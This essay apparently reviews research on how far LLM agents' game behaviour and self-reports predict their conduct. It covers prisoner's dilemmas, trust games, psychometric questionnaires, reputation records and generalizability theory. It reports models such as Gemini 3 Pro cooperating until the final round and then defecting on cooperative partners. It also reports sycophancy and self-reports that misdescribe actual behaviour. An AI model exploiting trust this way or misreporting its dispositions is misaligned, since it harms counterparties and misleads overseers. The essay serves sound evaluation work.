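| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of its 61 games in round nine and in none of them in round ten. This behavior is consistent in the sense that the model made the same choice in the same situation, defecting in every final round across several games and many opponents. It has a stable conditional disposition to cooperate with a cooperative partner while more rounds remain and to defect in the last round.

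The data don't show exactly what triggers the switch. These games all lasted ten rounds and the prompt said so, so "round ten", "the last round" and "no chance of retaliation" always coincided. Games of five or fifteen rounds would show whether the number matters, and games with no announced end would show whether the model defects only when the prompt says which round is last.

If its partner cooperates throughout a ten-round game, an agent that always repays cooperation makes the same first nine moves as one that repays it until the last round. An observer has to see the last round to distinguish them, and watching only the first nine rounds of a hundred more games wouldn't help. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro were less than two points apart in round nine and 57 points apart in round ten.

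An average cooperation rate hides the rule an agent follows, even when the last round is included. An agent that cooperates for nine rounds and then defects has a cooperation rate of 90%. If every round is worth the same, its partner loses little, but in a business deal where the largest payment comes at the end, the same agent could ruin its partner. A stranger who makes a single deal with the agent, with no prospect of another, is in a still worse position, because that deal resembles the last round more than the first nine.

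Affonso interprets the steadier Claude models as valuing cooperation in itself, and Gemini 3 as building trust in order to exploit it. The choices don't establish either motive. As Affonso acknowledges, the Claude models may not have reasoned backward from the last round. They may also have been responding to the partner's previous move without giving the round number much weight. Steady cooperation doesn't hold across the whole Claude family, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation nearly halved in the last round. Last-round defection isn't unique to Google's models either, since GPT-4.1 did almost the same. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, also found a shift towards defection at the end of games in a study of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large.

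### How models respond to a partner's last move

A model's cooperation rate depends heavily on the partners it meets, so Affonso also calculated how often each model cooperated immediately after its partner cooperated and immediately after its partner defected.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
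| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the two rates are 88 percentage points apart, while the overall rates of the most and least cooperative of the 25 models are only 70 points apart. In these games, cooperating first with Opus therefore made a bigger difference than switching from the least to the most cooperative model. With GPT-5 Nano, the partner's behavior made almost no difference.

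These rates also help correct for differences between the models' partners. Partners had cooperated before 72% of Opus 4.6's decisions but only 50% of Haiku 4.5's. If Opus had met Haiku's mix of partners and responded at its own two rates, it would have cooperated in about 49% of the rounds after the first instead of 68%. Haiku cooperated in 37%, so the gap would shrink from 31 points to about 12. This probably overcorrects, since some partners cooperated with Opus only because it had cooperated with them.

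The last round also distorts the comparison. Gemini 3 Pro's 77.5% includes all the final rounds in which it defected on a partner who had just cooperated. If partners cooperated about as often before the final round as before earlier ones, the model's rate in earlier rounds was about 87%, close to Opus's.

Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders because they almost never cooperated right after a defection, but a player that copies its partner's last move would also defect then. A grudge shows only when the player keeps defecting after its partner returns to cooperating, and the two rates don't isolate those cases. Oddly, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after a defection. Pooling ten games could produce this result even if Llama followed no such rule, if partners defected most in the games where Llama cooperated most.

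There is a further problem with inferring reciprocity from these two rates. Consider an agent that always repeats its own first move and plays against a copy of itself that starts the same way. It would cooperate 100% of the time after cooperation and 0% after defection, like a perfect reciprocator, without ever taking its partner into account. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to consider both players' last moves. Write p(CD) for the chance that a model cooperates when it cooperated in the last round and its partner defected, and likewise for the other three combinations. Then

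reciprocity = [p(CC) + p(DC)] / 2 − [p(CD) + p(DD)] / 2

persistence = [p(CC) + p(CD)] / 2 − [p(DC) + p(DD)] / 2.

A player that copies its partner has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0. A player that copies itself has the opposite.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, calculated persistence and reciprocity for five models that each played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself, 10,000 games in all. Persistence was larger than reciprocity in every model, though only modestly in Claude Haiku 4.5. In Qwen3 235B, reciprocity was negative. This fits the earlier point that when a model cooperates for fifty rounds in one conversation, the later rounds may depend heavily on the first.

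But some of that persistence probably comes from the instructions. Half the players were described in their prompts as cooperative and the other half as selfish. The two groups cooperated at different rates, so a player's last move partly indicates which instruction it had, and that alone makes the last move a good predictor of the next. The difference was largest in Qwen3 235B, which cooperated far more often when described as selfish. Calculating persistence separately for each instruction would remove this effect.

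### Labels, temperature, language and units

Several features of how a game is presented change the results without changing what a player should do. As with translated questionnaires, these features distort comparisons between models most when they raise one model's score and lower another's.

Bias from option labels is the easiest kind to deal with. Affonso randomised the letters and their order, so a preference for a letter or a position should mostly average out. Han and colleagues always made cooperation Option B, so a preference for B would have counted as cooperation.

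The answer format also affects models' choices. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models in the dictator game and three other games. The models could answer with any number in some runs and chose from a list of 21 amounts in others. The list significantly changed the average choice in 11 of 20 combinations of model and role. Repeating only one version would not have revealed this effect. Without the list, GPT-4o gave away exactly half the money in all 100 runs of the dictator game.

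Wang and colleagues found no effect of temperature, between 0 and 1, on how consistent a model's choices were with one another across 25 budgeting decisions. This is reassuring about coherence but is little evidence about cooperation, which temperature can still change a great deal when a model is almost equally likely to cooperate or not.

The scale of the payoffs had a surprisingly large effect. Han and colleagues multiplied all the penalties in their game by the same number, using ten values from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the game's incentives unchanged.

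| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at one penalty scale and the most cooperative at another. Cooperation changed most at the smallest scales, where the penalties were mostly fractions. Changes that differed between models accounted for three times as much variance as the change they shared. Changing the units can therefore change how models rank, although cooperation still depended more on the model than on the units.

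The effect of units also varied about twofold within each model depending on the language of the prompt. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then told the model to maximise its reward, and this faulty wording may have caused part of the difference.

### Trust games

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) studied trust games using data collected from the public websites of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. The sender had 12 points and could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them, and the amount sent was tripled. The models played a one-round version, a six-round version, and a version of up to six rounds that a die roll could end early.

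Without an assigned character, all three models sent about half their points in the single-round game, as people did. They behaved less consistently in the two longer games, although those games were nearly the same. When told to play selfishly, Claude opened by sending 66% of its points in the six-round game but only 18% in the version with the die.

Ou and colleagues also examined whether senders reacted to their partners. The table shows how the share sent in the next round changed, in percentage points, when the receiver returned 10 points more. The models had no assigned character.

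| Sender | Six rounds | Up to six rounds, with a die |
|---|---|---|
| People | +14.3 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Bard | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Claude | −2.3 | −1.4 |

Ou and colleagues conclude that the models' occasional reactions were probably random. That fits Bard, whose reaction changed direction between the games, but not Claude, which sent less after a generous return in both games and also did so with each assigned character. Claude's reaction was reproducible, though it was small and the opposite of the human one.

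The procedure may also have hidden reactions that the models would otherwise have shown. In each request, a model played both sides of several games, five at a time in the longer versions, so it had no separate partner to respond to, and the games in one conversation could influence each other. Affonso's models faced an opponent whose moves they didn't choose, and many of them reacted strongly to its last move. Those models were also newer, so the difference in results could come from the models or only from the test.

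## Whether test scores predict conduct in other tasks

Games show what a model does, but a thorough test takes many rounds against many partners, while a questionnaire takes minutes. A questionnaire could stand in for the games if its scores had predictive validity, which researchers usually express as the correlation between a test score and a measure of behaviour outside the test. Noise in either measurement lowers it:

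observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the behaviour measure).

If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.50, a perfect relationship between the traits they measure would produce an observed correlation of 0.69. But if the true correlation is zero, the observed one will be about zero however reliable the test is.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found that models' self-reports were consistent across runs but did little to predict their behavior. Contreras wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, so that weak prediction couldn't be blamed on questions designed for humans, like those about parties and moods. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times. The five resulting scales had alphas of at least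 0.93, and scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or more. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests. On average, the self-reports correlated with these ratings at 0.09. The ratings were noisy, but reliable enough to have shown correlations of 0.55 to 0.78.

Self-reports best predicted people's ratings for verbosity, with a correlation of 0.40, though with only 25 models the 95% interval includes zero. For guardedness, the quality that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reports placed it far below the average model in guardedness, while people rated it slightly above average. When Contreras collected self-reports of the same tendencies using rating scales and short multiple-choice scenarios, the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated.

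### Personality scores and laboratory tasks

The best-known evidence of a gap between test scores and conduct comes from *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 12 models the Big Five Inventory and a self-control questionnaire, followed by tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining points for good cards and losing them for bad ones. A word-association task measured stereotyping. To measure honesty, the researchers compared the model's confidence in its factual answers with its accuracy, and with its confidence when it reviewed those answers. To measure sycophancy, they had the model answer a moral dilemma before and after a user expressed the opposite opinion.

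Most links between traits and tasks had an expected direction based on research on people. For example, people with more self-control take fewer risks. In the models, about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, when chance alone would give 50%. Qwen3 235B was the only model that clearly beat chance, at 82%.

The 52% measures resemblance to people, not whether test scores predict conduct. If more agreeable models were reliably less sycophantic, their agreeableness scores would still predict sycophancy, but in the opposite direction from people's. If there were no links, only about 5% should have been significant, so some of the 24% may be real links that people don't share.

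Another weakness of the results for individual models is that they compare runs of one model under three system prompts and three temperatures. Trait scores may differ between such runs mostly because of noise, which wouldn't predict conduct in other tasks. The results also provide little evidence about whether the more agreeable of two models is more sycophantic.

The study's experiment with assigned personalities is easier to interpret. Instructions to be agreeable sharply raised the models' self-reported agreeableness but had a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy. An operator who gives an agent a friendly personality and checks it with a questionnaire will therefore conclude that the instruction worked, whether or not it changed the agent's behavior.

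### Advice in matched dilemmas

Defenders of questionnaires could object that a moral dilemma is too specific to test a trait as broad as agreeableness. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched questionnaire statements and dilemmas much more closely. They reworded 155 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness to describe the advice a model gives. From these they built 2,262 dilemmas, each with one option that fits the statement and one that contradicts it, and had people check the match. In one dilemma, a flash sale on a dream trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking, while the human respondents all preferred to wait.

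All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time in dilemmas that divided people. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the share of impulsive advice also depends on how tempting the impulsive option is in each dilemma. A model that is cautious by ordinary standards could still recommend most of the gambles in a set if they were very attractive.

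More seriously, self-reports often failed to predict how the models ranked against one another. Random variation in the advice is unlikely to explain this. Even when people were evenly split, repeated answers from one model agreed more than 91% of the time on average, so the models had consistent habits of advising that their self-reports described poorly.

### Stated intentions within one conversation

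Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether the earlier failure came from using broad traits. In people, such traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a particular behaviour, while stated intentions about that behaviour correlate with it at about 0.47. They therefore asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions for the exact task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in this card game. They used four tasks and, for each model, 54 combinations of temperature, system prompt and questionnaire slant. The models answered the questionnaire either before the task in the same conversation or in a separate conversation.

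The table gives the correlation between self-report and behaviour in each arrangement. The last column shows how closely behaviour matched between the two arrangements. The self-report is the model's stated intention, except in the honesty task, where it is the model's stated attitude.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Match in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
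| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, more specific questions clearly predicted conduct better than Big Five scores did. They averaged 0.40 across the first three tasks, close to the human figure, while Big Five scores reached at most 0.07 on the same tasks.

But a model's questionnaire answers can match its conduct within a conversation without any self-knowledge, because the answers stay in its input while it does the task. If the model has stated a strong intention to resist social pressure, resisting is the natural way to continue the transcript, even if the model would have given in without the questionnaire. The slant of the questions can also influence conduct. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it, although nobody had told them to.

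The sycophancy results fit this explanation. When the questionnaire was in a separate conversation, the models' self-reports stayed similar (the two sets correlated at 0.59), but their behaviour no longer matched what it had been, so the questionnaire had been shaping the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Honesty was much more consistent between the two setups, which suggests that both the self-reports and the behaviour reflect something about the model that persists across sessions.

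Implicit bias is an odd case because a model gave more stereotyped answers under the settings in which it expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes. Someone who knew about this reversal could predict the behaviour quite well from the self-report, but anyone who took the self-report at face value would get the direction wrong.

When the tasks were pooled, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations. Claude 4.5 Haiku went from 0.75 to 0.65 and Llama 3.3 70B from 0.38 to 0.66, while Qwen 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Assigning the models 30 different characters generally made self-reports more consistent between conversations but didn't restore the correlation in any model that had lost it.

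These correlations compare a model with itself under different settings. They can't tell a user which of two models to choose.

### A risk survey that predicted advice

In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) compared models with one another and got the most encouraging result for questionnaires. They started with 54 models from six companies and kept the 29 that passed tests of competence and consistency. Each model took two surveys about risk and two sets of lottery questions. In the 30-item main survey, respondents rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to do things like take a skydiving class.

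An experiment with 547 people examined advice on real dilemmas. In one task, 254 participants described two risky decisions from their own lives, such as whether to start a new career, then said whether they preferred a riskier reply from Grok 4.20 or a safer one from GPT-5.6 Terra. The other 293 wrote their own replies to such dilemmas. All 547 also completed the main survey and a set of lotteries with a chance of real winnings. The models did both advice tasks, and another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged which of two written replies was riskier.

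The survey accounted for 28% of the variance in how much the 29 models preferred the riskier advice, a correlation of about 0.53. Its correlation with the riskiness of the advice they wrote, calculated from the published scores, was about 0.39. The lotteries predicted neither. In people, the survey's correlation with preferred advice was only about 0.13, and it did not predict the advice they wrote. The lotteries did not predict which advice people preferred.

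Fish and colleagues describe the survey's predictive power as "amplified" in models. Averaging may explain much of the difference between models and people, as it had a similar effect in Epstein's studies of people. A person's preference score came from two dilemmas, while a model's came from 508, each repeated three times. A fair comparison would score each model on two randomly chosen dilemmas.

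The lotteries failed to predict advice partly because many models treated them as arithmetic. With prizes of 10 dollars, 14 of the 29 models got the score that comes from always choosing the higher expected value. A test on which half the respondents tie, like the invented group A earlier, does little to distinguish them. Raising the prizes to between a thousand and a billion dollars spread the scores out, but they still didn't predict advice. Claude Opus 5 was fairly willing to go whitewater rafting, yet took a certain $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million. The researchers suggest that Claude's survey score reflects openness to experience more than a taste for financial risk. That may be so, but answers to the survey's financial questions alone were inconsistent with the lottery choices in much the same way.

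The survey is a weak guide to any one choice. With a correlation of 0.39, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models will give the riskier advice about 63% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores. The differences in advice are also small. In a separate analysis, each extra point on the survey was associated with an increase of 5 percentage points in replies recommending the riskier option. The most and least risk-tolerant of the 29 models were only 1.28 survey points apart, so their expected difference is about 6.5 percentage points.

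This may also explain the study's apparent conflict with that of Taubenfeld and colleagues. A test that puts 63% of pairs in the right order gets more than a third wrong, so one group could reasonably report that self-reports predict advice and another that they often don't.

Much of the link between survey scores and advice comes from differences between companies. Claude models mostly scored high on the survey and were the least averse to risky advice, while OpenAI's models scored lower and were more averse. Subtracting each company's average from its models' published scores reduces the correlation with preferred advice from 0.53 to about 0.09. The correlation with written advice only falls from 0.39 to 0.34, but that second figure is uncertain because there are so few models per company. A user may learn something from the survey when choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI, but will learn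 little about which advice the models prefer when choosing between two Claude models.

Fish and colleagues also tested seven newer models. Two failed the consistency or competence tests, and the other five, including GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, loosely followed the earlier trend. Five models are too few to measure a correlation of this size, but testing whether the trend predicts results for new models is more useful than analyzing the old ones again.

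More capable models gave more consistent answers on all eight tests. Models' survey answers predicted their written advice better when they reasoned more, and did not clearly predict it at the lowest reasoning setting. Hägele and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning on safety tasks, but they measured consistency differently.

### The 25 excluded models

Leaving out inconsistent models is defensible. If a model's answers to the same question vary widely, their average doesn't reflect a stable preference, and including the model would mostly add noise. Selecting for consistency is also unlikely to create a false link between test scores and conduct, because the filters did not depend on whether a model was cautious or bold.

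Because of the exclusions, however, the survey has been shown to predict advice only among models that are already consistent in their survey answers, lottery choices and advice. To check that a model's advice is consistent, a tester must have it write several replies to each dilemma and have a judge compare them, which already provides much of the evidence about advice that the survey was supposed to make unnecessary. The researchers present the survey as a low-effort way to assess a new model, but a new model's survey score alone doesn't show whether the trend applies to it.

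The consistency cutoffs also excluded more of some companies' models than others. Seven of Anthropic's nine models and all three of xAI's passed, compared with two of DeepSeek's nine and one of Moonshot's six. The finding is therefore largely about four American companies. The researchers had no natural cutoff to use and chose lenient ones. Correlations for all 54 models, and for stricter and looser cutoffs, would show how much the result depends on that choice.

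### Whether an answer habit could produce the link

The main risk survey averages likelihood ratings for risky activities. A higher rating always counts as more willingness to take risks, so the score doesn't correct for a habit of choosing high numbers. Since such habits accounted for most of the differences between models in the work of Meyer and colleagues, they probably explain some of the spread in survey scores.

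A broad tendency to say yes could better explain the link with written advice than a preference for high numbers. A model inclined to agree might rate many activities as likely and also encourage users to go ahead with whatever they are considering, which is often the risky option. Its survey score would then predict its advice without measuring its attitude to risk. A preference for high numbers can't easily explain the link because the advice contains no rating scale. It would more likely add noise to the survey and weaken the correlation.

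Fish and colleagues also tested whether models tell users what they want to hear, and found no clear sign that advice became riskier when the user was more risk-tolerant. But that test wouldn't detect a model that encourages cautious and bold users alike. Dilemmas in which the user proposes the safe option would distinguish agreeableness from risk-seeking, since an agreeable model would endorse that option and a risk-seeking one would argue against it. Survey items on which a high number means caution would also help.

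Using a model as judge raises a separate doubt. Contreras found that models' self-reports on one broad scale of being a good assistant correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same models. The gap was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that models' ratings can reflect a standard that people don't share. Riskiness is more concrete than being a good assistant, and two other judges ranked the 29 models almost exactly as Gemini did, though their agreement could also reflect a shared bias. Human labels matched Gemini's exactly 66% of the time, against 39% expected by chance, but people labelled only replies from Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.6 Terra, two models chosen because they were far apart. Nobody has checked the judge against people on the closer comparisons that determine most of the ranking.

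A model might encourage a career change because it favors risk or because it tends to agree with the user. The difference hardly matters to a user who only wants to know which model will encourage the change, but it matters when the situation changes, because the two causes predict different advice to someone who is inclined to stay put.

### Predicting decisions from a belief about the case

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports much stronger predictions, though it did not measure traits. It tested whether a model's answers about a particular case fit together as if it held a belief about that case. The study used three domains: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. Nine models answered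 16 prompts about each of 500 cases per domain. In three prompts, the models judged how likely something was, and in the other thirteen they made a decision.

From some of the answers, the researchers inferred a single number z for each case, the model's degree of belief. They then used it to predict the other answers. For decisions with a stated threshold τ, the chance p of acting follows

logit(p) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τ)),

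where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and α and β are constants fitted to the model's earlier answers. The model should become more likely to act as its belief rises above the threshold. For example, a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 is worth taking if the chance of winning exceeds 20%. A bet that wins 2 or loses 1 requires more than 33.3%. A model that puts the chance at 25% should take the first bet and decline the second.

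The same thresholds can be expressed as a direct instruction, as how much worse one kind of error is than the other, or as a bet. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two of these framings and predicted decisions in the third, then repeated the test across domains. For the most capable models, the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the variance in decisions, whether the framing, the domain, or both were new. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also tended to require a higher probability when the choice was framed as a bet, an effect largely absent from GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model examined.

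For the best models, a single direct question asking for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive performance that came from using all the other answers. The response to that question is also a self-report, but it concerns a kidney patient rather than the model's own character.

The figures are not comparable with a correlation between a trait score and behaviour, because the variation here is between cases. An elderly patient with diabetes and a healthy young one differ greatly in risk, and any competent model will treat them differently. The 60 to 80% measures improvement over guessing the same average for every case. Asking a different model about the patient would probably give some of that improvement, so the result doesn't isolate what is specific to the model being tested.

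Beliefs also changed within a session. The researchers had two of the models reason about a case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Around half the variation in a model's stated probabilities for the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning, and sometimes much better. A probability obtained in one session is therefore a good but imperfect guide to a decision in another.

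### Which pairings have worked

The table lists the main pairings, strongest first. The third column matters as much as the last, because a test can predict how one model's behaviour varies without helping anyone choose between models.

| Test | Behaviour | Compared across | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other answers about the same case | Decisions in new framings and domains | Cases | R² of 0.6 to 0.8 in the most capable models |
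| Stated attitude to honesty, separate conversation | Honesty about confidence | Settings of one model | r = 0.53 |
| Risk survey | Riskiness of preferred advice | Models | r = 0.53 |
| Self-reported verbosity | Verbosity as rated by people | Models | r = 0.40, uncertain |
| Risk survey | Riskiness of written advice | Models | r = 0.39 |
| Stated intention, separate conversation | Sycophancy | Settings of one model | r = −0.07 |
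| Big Five traits, same conversation | Card game, honesty, sycophancy | Settings of one model | r of 0.07 or less |

Questions about a specific case or task have mostly predicted conduct better than questions about character. But a close match between questions and task isn't enough, since Taubenfeld and colleagues built their dilemmas directly from the questionnaire statements and the statements still predicted advice poorly. The behaviour also has to stay much the same when the questionnaire is absent, which was true of honesty to a fair degree but not of sycophancy. Broad personality scores have been the weakest predictors, and they were also unrelated to the working habits that Zhao and colleagues found in agents' records.

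None of these studies tested whether a model's self-report predicts that it will cooperate with a partner or keep an agreement, so a stranger considering a deal with an agent has no validated questionnaire to use. If the operator allows it, a better test would be to offer the agent the terms of the deal in several fresh sessions, with its usual system prompt, and see what it decides. Asking the agent first whether it is trustworthy could make those decisions look better than the ones it makes when nobody has asked.

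## What a record of past behaviour allows one to predict

A trial run of the deal isn't always possible. The operator may refuse one, and then the stranger has only the record of fifty cooperative games. A forecast based on that record depends on four premises:

1. The record is of this agent.
2. The recorded acts show a disposition to cooperate.
3. The disposition covers the next situation.
4. The agent has not changed since.

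Small doubts about each premise add up. If the stranger is 90% sure of each of the four premises and the doubts are independent, the probability that all four hold is about 66%. The agent may still cooperate if a premise fails, but the stranger then knows no more about this agent than about any other. If half of all agents would cooperate in the deal, the forecast probability of cooperation is about 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.5, or 83%.

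### Whether the record is of this agent

A record of past behaviour is attached to a name, and the software running under that name can change. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 access points sold by three unofficial resellers, supposedly to well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares the answers with those of known models. On one set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. A failed test is only probable evidence of a swap, and unofficial resellers are an unusually bad case, but a stranger often can't tell how an agent's operator buys its model.

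Operators can also give the same software a new name. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) noted in *The Beta Reputation System* that dishonest sellers can get rid of bad feedback by starting again under a new name. This is especially easy for software agents. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) discuss in *Tempting the Agent* ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public blockchain registries of agents' identities and reputations. An agent's history is visible to everyone in such a registry, but anyone can cheaply create a new identity. An agent with a clean record over fifty games may therefore belong to an operator who has already abandoned three identities with bad records.

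Audits can answer part of this objection. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method that needs nothing from a service except the text it returns. The method measures how unlikely each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. The paper tests it on services advertised as running Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. When a cheaper model secretly answered 10% of requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with a false-alarm rate of no more than 6.9% on honest services. The auditor has to know the probability the advertised model assigns to each reply, which is hard for an outsider to work out if the model is closed. Auditing the model also does not reveal whether the operator has used other names.

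### Whether the acts show a disposition

An agent that cooperates in fifty games with a cooperative partner may be cooperating with everyone, copying its partner, following an instruction or always picking option A. These explanations fit the record equally well, so an observer who initially thought copying was three times as likely as universal cooperation should still think so after the fiftieth game. One game in which the partner defects first would distinguish those two explanations better than another fifty games like the earlier ones.

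It is sometimes possible to predict behaviour without knowing its cause. All four agents will cooperate in round fifty-one if the partner, the instruction and the labels stay the same. An agent that cooperates because of its system prompt still has a disposition to cooperate, although its operator can easily remove it by changing the prompt. The premise is easy to defend if it is narrowed to a claim such as "this agent, with this prompt, cooperates with cooperative partners in this game", but the narrower claim implies less about how the agent would behave in a business deal.

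### Whether the disposition covers the next situation

How far a record extends to other situations is the subject of generalizability theory, a branch of the theory of test scores. It divides a score into parts:

score = overall average + model + situation + model-by-situation + residual.

The model part is how much more cooperative a model is than others on average. The situation part is how much a situation raises or lowers cooperation in all models. The model-by-situation part is how far a model's cooperation in a particular situation departs from what the first two parts predict, and it includes the conditional dispositions that psychologists found in people. The residual is what changes from run to run.

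Suppose a tester runs each model k times in each of s situations and averages the scores. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the differences between those averages that comes from the model part:

G = Var(model) / [Var(model) + Var(model-by-situation) / s + Var(residual) / (s × k)].

Adding runs reduces only the residual, while adding situations also reduces the model-by-situation part. The table shows the result assuming variances of 0.2 for the model part, 0.5 for the model-by-situation part and 0.3 for the residual.

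| Situations | Runs in each | Total runs | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.93 |

Increasing the number of runs in the same situation from one to fifty raises the coefficient only from 0.20 to 0.28, and more runs could never raise it above 0.29. Similarly, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using the theory with language models, points out that agreement between runs supports conclusions only about the one prompt and model used in those runs.

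The formula leaves out the situation part because it doesn't affect how models rank. For questions about absolute levels, such as how often one agent will cooperate, the tutorial recommends the dependability coefficient, a stricter figure that adds Var(situation) / s to the denominator. If the situation part has a variance of 0.3, dependability is 0.20 for fifty runs in one situation and 0.70 for five runs in each of ten situations.

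These variances are invented, and real ones depend on what the tester measures. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three kinds of scaffold (software that organises a model's work). The coefficient for a combined safety score was 0.25, partly because the same scaffold could shift two models' results in opposite directions. With a scaffold that splits a question into pieces, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4. Six models are too few for a precise estimate of the coefficient, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88. Gringras concludes that a single combined score is not a sound basis for deciding whether to deploy a model.

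Skill may be more consistent across situations than safety. *MedicalHarness* (2026) tested five models on medical tasks with different harnesses. The choice of model accounted for 36% to 73% of the variance in scores, and the interaction between model and harness for only 9% to 14%. A good record on medical tasks may therefore predict performance with a new harness better than a good safety record predicts safety on a new benchmark, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies varied different things.

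The formula also assumes that the tested situations are a fair sample of the situations being predicted. Ten versions of the prisoner's dilemma count as ten situations for predicting behaviour in an eleventh version, but they may count as little more than one for predicting behaviour in a dispute over an invoice.

### Moving the estimate towards the average

An unusually good record probably owes something to luck or to the situation, so the best forecast lies between the record and the average for similar agents. The psychologist Truman Kelley's formula, which Brennan and Lee (2022), in *Correcting for Bias*, write out for test scores, gives the position:

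estimate = R × observed score + (1 − R) × group average,

where R is the reliability of the score. For a forecast about other situations, R should be the generalizability coefficient and not the test-retest figure.

Suppose an agent cooperated in 90% of its games and similar agents cooperated in 50% of theirs. If all the games came from one situation, with a coefficient of 0.28, the agent's estimated cooperation rate in a new situation is 0.28 × 90 + 0.72 × 50, or about 61%. If they came from ten situations, with a coefficient of 0.78, the estimate is about 81%. Using a test-retest reliability of 0.99 instead would give almost 90%, which is right for the next round of the same game but far too high for a different situation.

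The new situation may have its own average. If similar agents cooperate in only 30% of invoice disputes, the stranger should start from 30% and add the part of the agent's 40-point lead that is likely to carry over. That gives 30 + 0.28 × 40, or 41%, for the record from one situation, and 61% for the record from ten. So an agent that cooperated in 90% of its past games is more likely than not to defect in an invoice dispute if those games all came from one situation.

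The estimate depends on which agents count as similar, and there is often no obvious choice. The group might be all language models, all agents from one developer or all purchasing agents, and each may have a different average. Kelley's formula gives the best estimate on average over many agents with the same record, but it will underestimate how often an agent that cooperates everywhere will cooperate.

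### How many acts a record is worth

Online markets have long turned records into forecasts in a different way. Jøsang and Ismail's beta reputation system starts by treating every cooperation rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c cooperative and d uncooperative acts, the likely rates follow a beta distribution, a curve that gets narrower as evidence accumulates. The expected chance that the next act is cooperative is

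(c + 1) / (c + d + 2).

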